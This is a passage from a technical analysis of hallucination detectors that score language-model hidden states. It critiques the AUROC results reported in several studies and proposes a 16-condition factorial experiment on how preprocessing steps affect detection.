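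Hidden Score performed about as weakly in later tests as in the original one. Sriramanan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.584 on FAVA-Annotation. Cheng and colleagues found an average of 0.598 on question-answering datasets, and Raimondi and colleagues measured 0.52 to 0.55 on summaries. Cheng and colleagues did not use FAVA-Annotation, so their result cannot be compared directly with the original to measure any decline.

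Even 0.598 is probably too high. Cheng and colleagues report more than 700 AUROCs for the three question-answering datasets, and none is below 0.5, although more than 50 lie between 0.50 and 0.52. Scores this uninformative should have AUROCs below 0.5 about half the time. The calculation most likely reversed a score's direction whenever its AUROC came out below 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.45 would appear as 0.55. A user without labels can't make this correction, and the reversal would hide cases in which false answers have smaller volumes than true ones.

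The choice of layer may also have hurt detection in the largest model. Cheng and colleagues list layer 15 for Hidden Score and layer 17 for EigenScore, both near the middle of a 32-layer model. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so if they used the same layer numbers there, the hidden states came from the first quarter of the network.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested several detectors on chains of reasoning, most over 1,000 tokens long, about internet protocol documents. One detector, spectral entropy, which they attribute to *LLM-Check*, had an AUROC of 0.501, while a method based on the meanings of several sampled answers reached 0.852. The name and short description of spectral entropy suggest that it measures the entropy of the eigenvalues and is not Hidden Score. A massive activation could cause this chance-level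 result by masking the other tokens, but so could a lack of signal in the eigenvalues.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The uncertainty about preprocessing is easy to resolve, because researchers can test different choices on saved hidden states without generating new answers. A suitable experiment would generate ten answers per question, label them, and store the hidden states of every layer before computing any scores. It would then apply each combination of four preprocessing steps to the same stored vectors.

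| Step | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Keep every token | Drop tokens at least ten times the median length |
| Clipping on a copy | Keep every value | Limit each coordinate to a range from ordinary reference tokens |
| Centring | Keep the mean | Subtract a reference mean |
| Whitening | Keep the variances | Multiply by a whitening matrix from reference text |

This factorial design has 16 conditions. The program should apply the steps in the order of the table and treat the reference vectors the same way as the answers. Whitening normally includes centring, so for whitening without centring, the program should apply the whitening matrix without subtracting the mean. For EigenScore, token removal means replacing a massive last token with the last ordinary token of the answer.

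Let $A(t,c,m,w)$ be the AUROC of a score, where each letter is 1 if token removal, clipping, centring or whitening is on, and 0 otherwise. The average effect of token removal is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{c,m,w}\big[A(1,c,m,w)-A(0,c,m,w)\big]$$

Each of the eight differences compares two conditions that differ only in token removal. The averages for the other three steps are calculated the same way. The design also shows how the steps interact. For example, clipping should help matrix entropy much less once the massive tokens are removed.

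Whitening rescales the eigenvalues, so the ridge term should be a fixed fraction of the average squared length of the preprocessed reference vectors. For Hidden Score, the whitening matrix should use shrinkage instead of truncation, because keeping only 256 components would make the determinant zero for any text with more than 256 tokens.

The test should compare models that have massive activations in different places, such as LLaMA2-13B, which has them only at the first token, and Mixtral-8x7B, which also has them at delimiters. If mixed endings are a problem for EigenScore, removing the tokens with massive activations should help in Mixtral and make no difference in LLaMA2-13B. Matrix entropy and D-Score should change in both models because their matrices include the first token. Removing a random ordinary token instead would show whether any gain comes from removing the massive activation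 or from using a smaller matrix.

Half of the questions should be used only to choose the layer, the ridge fraction and D-Score's $\tau$, and the other half for a single final test. The best layer may change after preprocessing, as it did for word similarity after standardization, so the test should report two comparisons. Using the same layer in every condition would measure the effect of preprocessing alone, while choosing the layer separately for each condition would measure what a user would gain.

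Because every condition uses the same answers, fairly small effects should be detectable. With 3,610 final test questions, as in Natural Questions, one AUROC has a standard error of about one point. If the results of two conditions have a 0.9 correlation, their difference has a standard error of about 0.45 points. The questions should come from several datasets, since Korun's strongest effect disappeared with more varied prompts.

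The report should also include AUROCs for three baselines, which are token count, number of distinct wordings and lexical similarity. These would show whether a preprocessing step raised a score's AUROC by making it a better measure of length. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, the last-token hidden states for ten answers to each of 3,610 questions take about 19 gigabytes, so the EigenScore part of the experiment would fit on an ordinary laptop.
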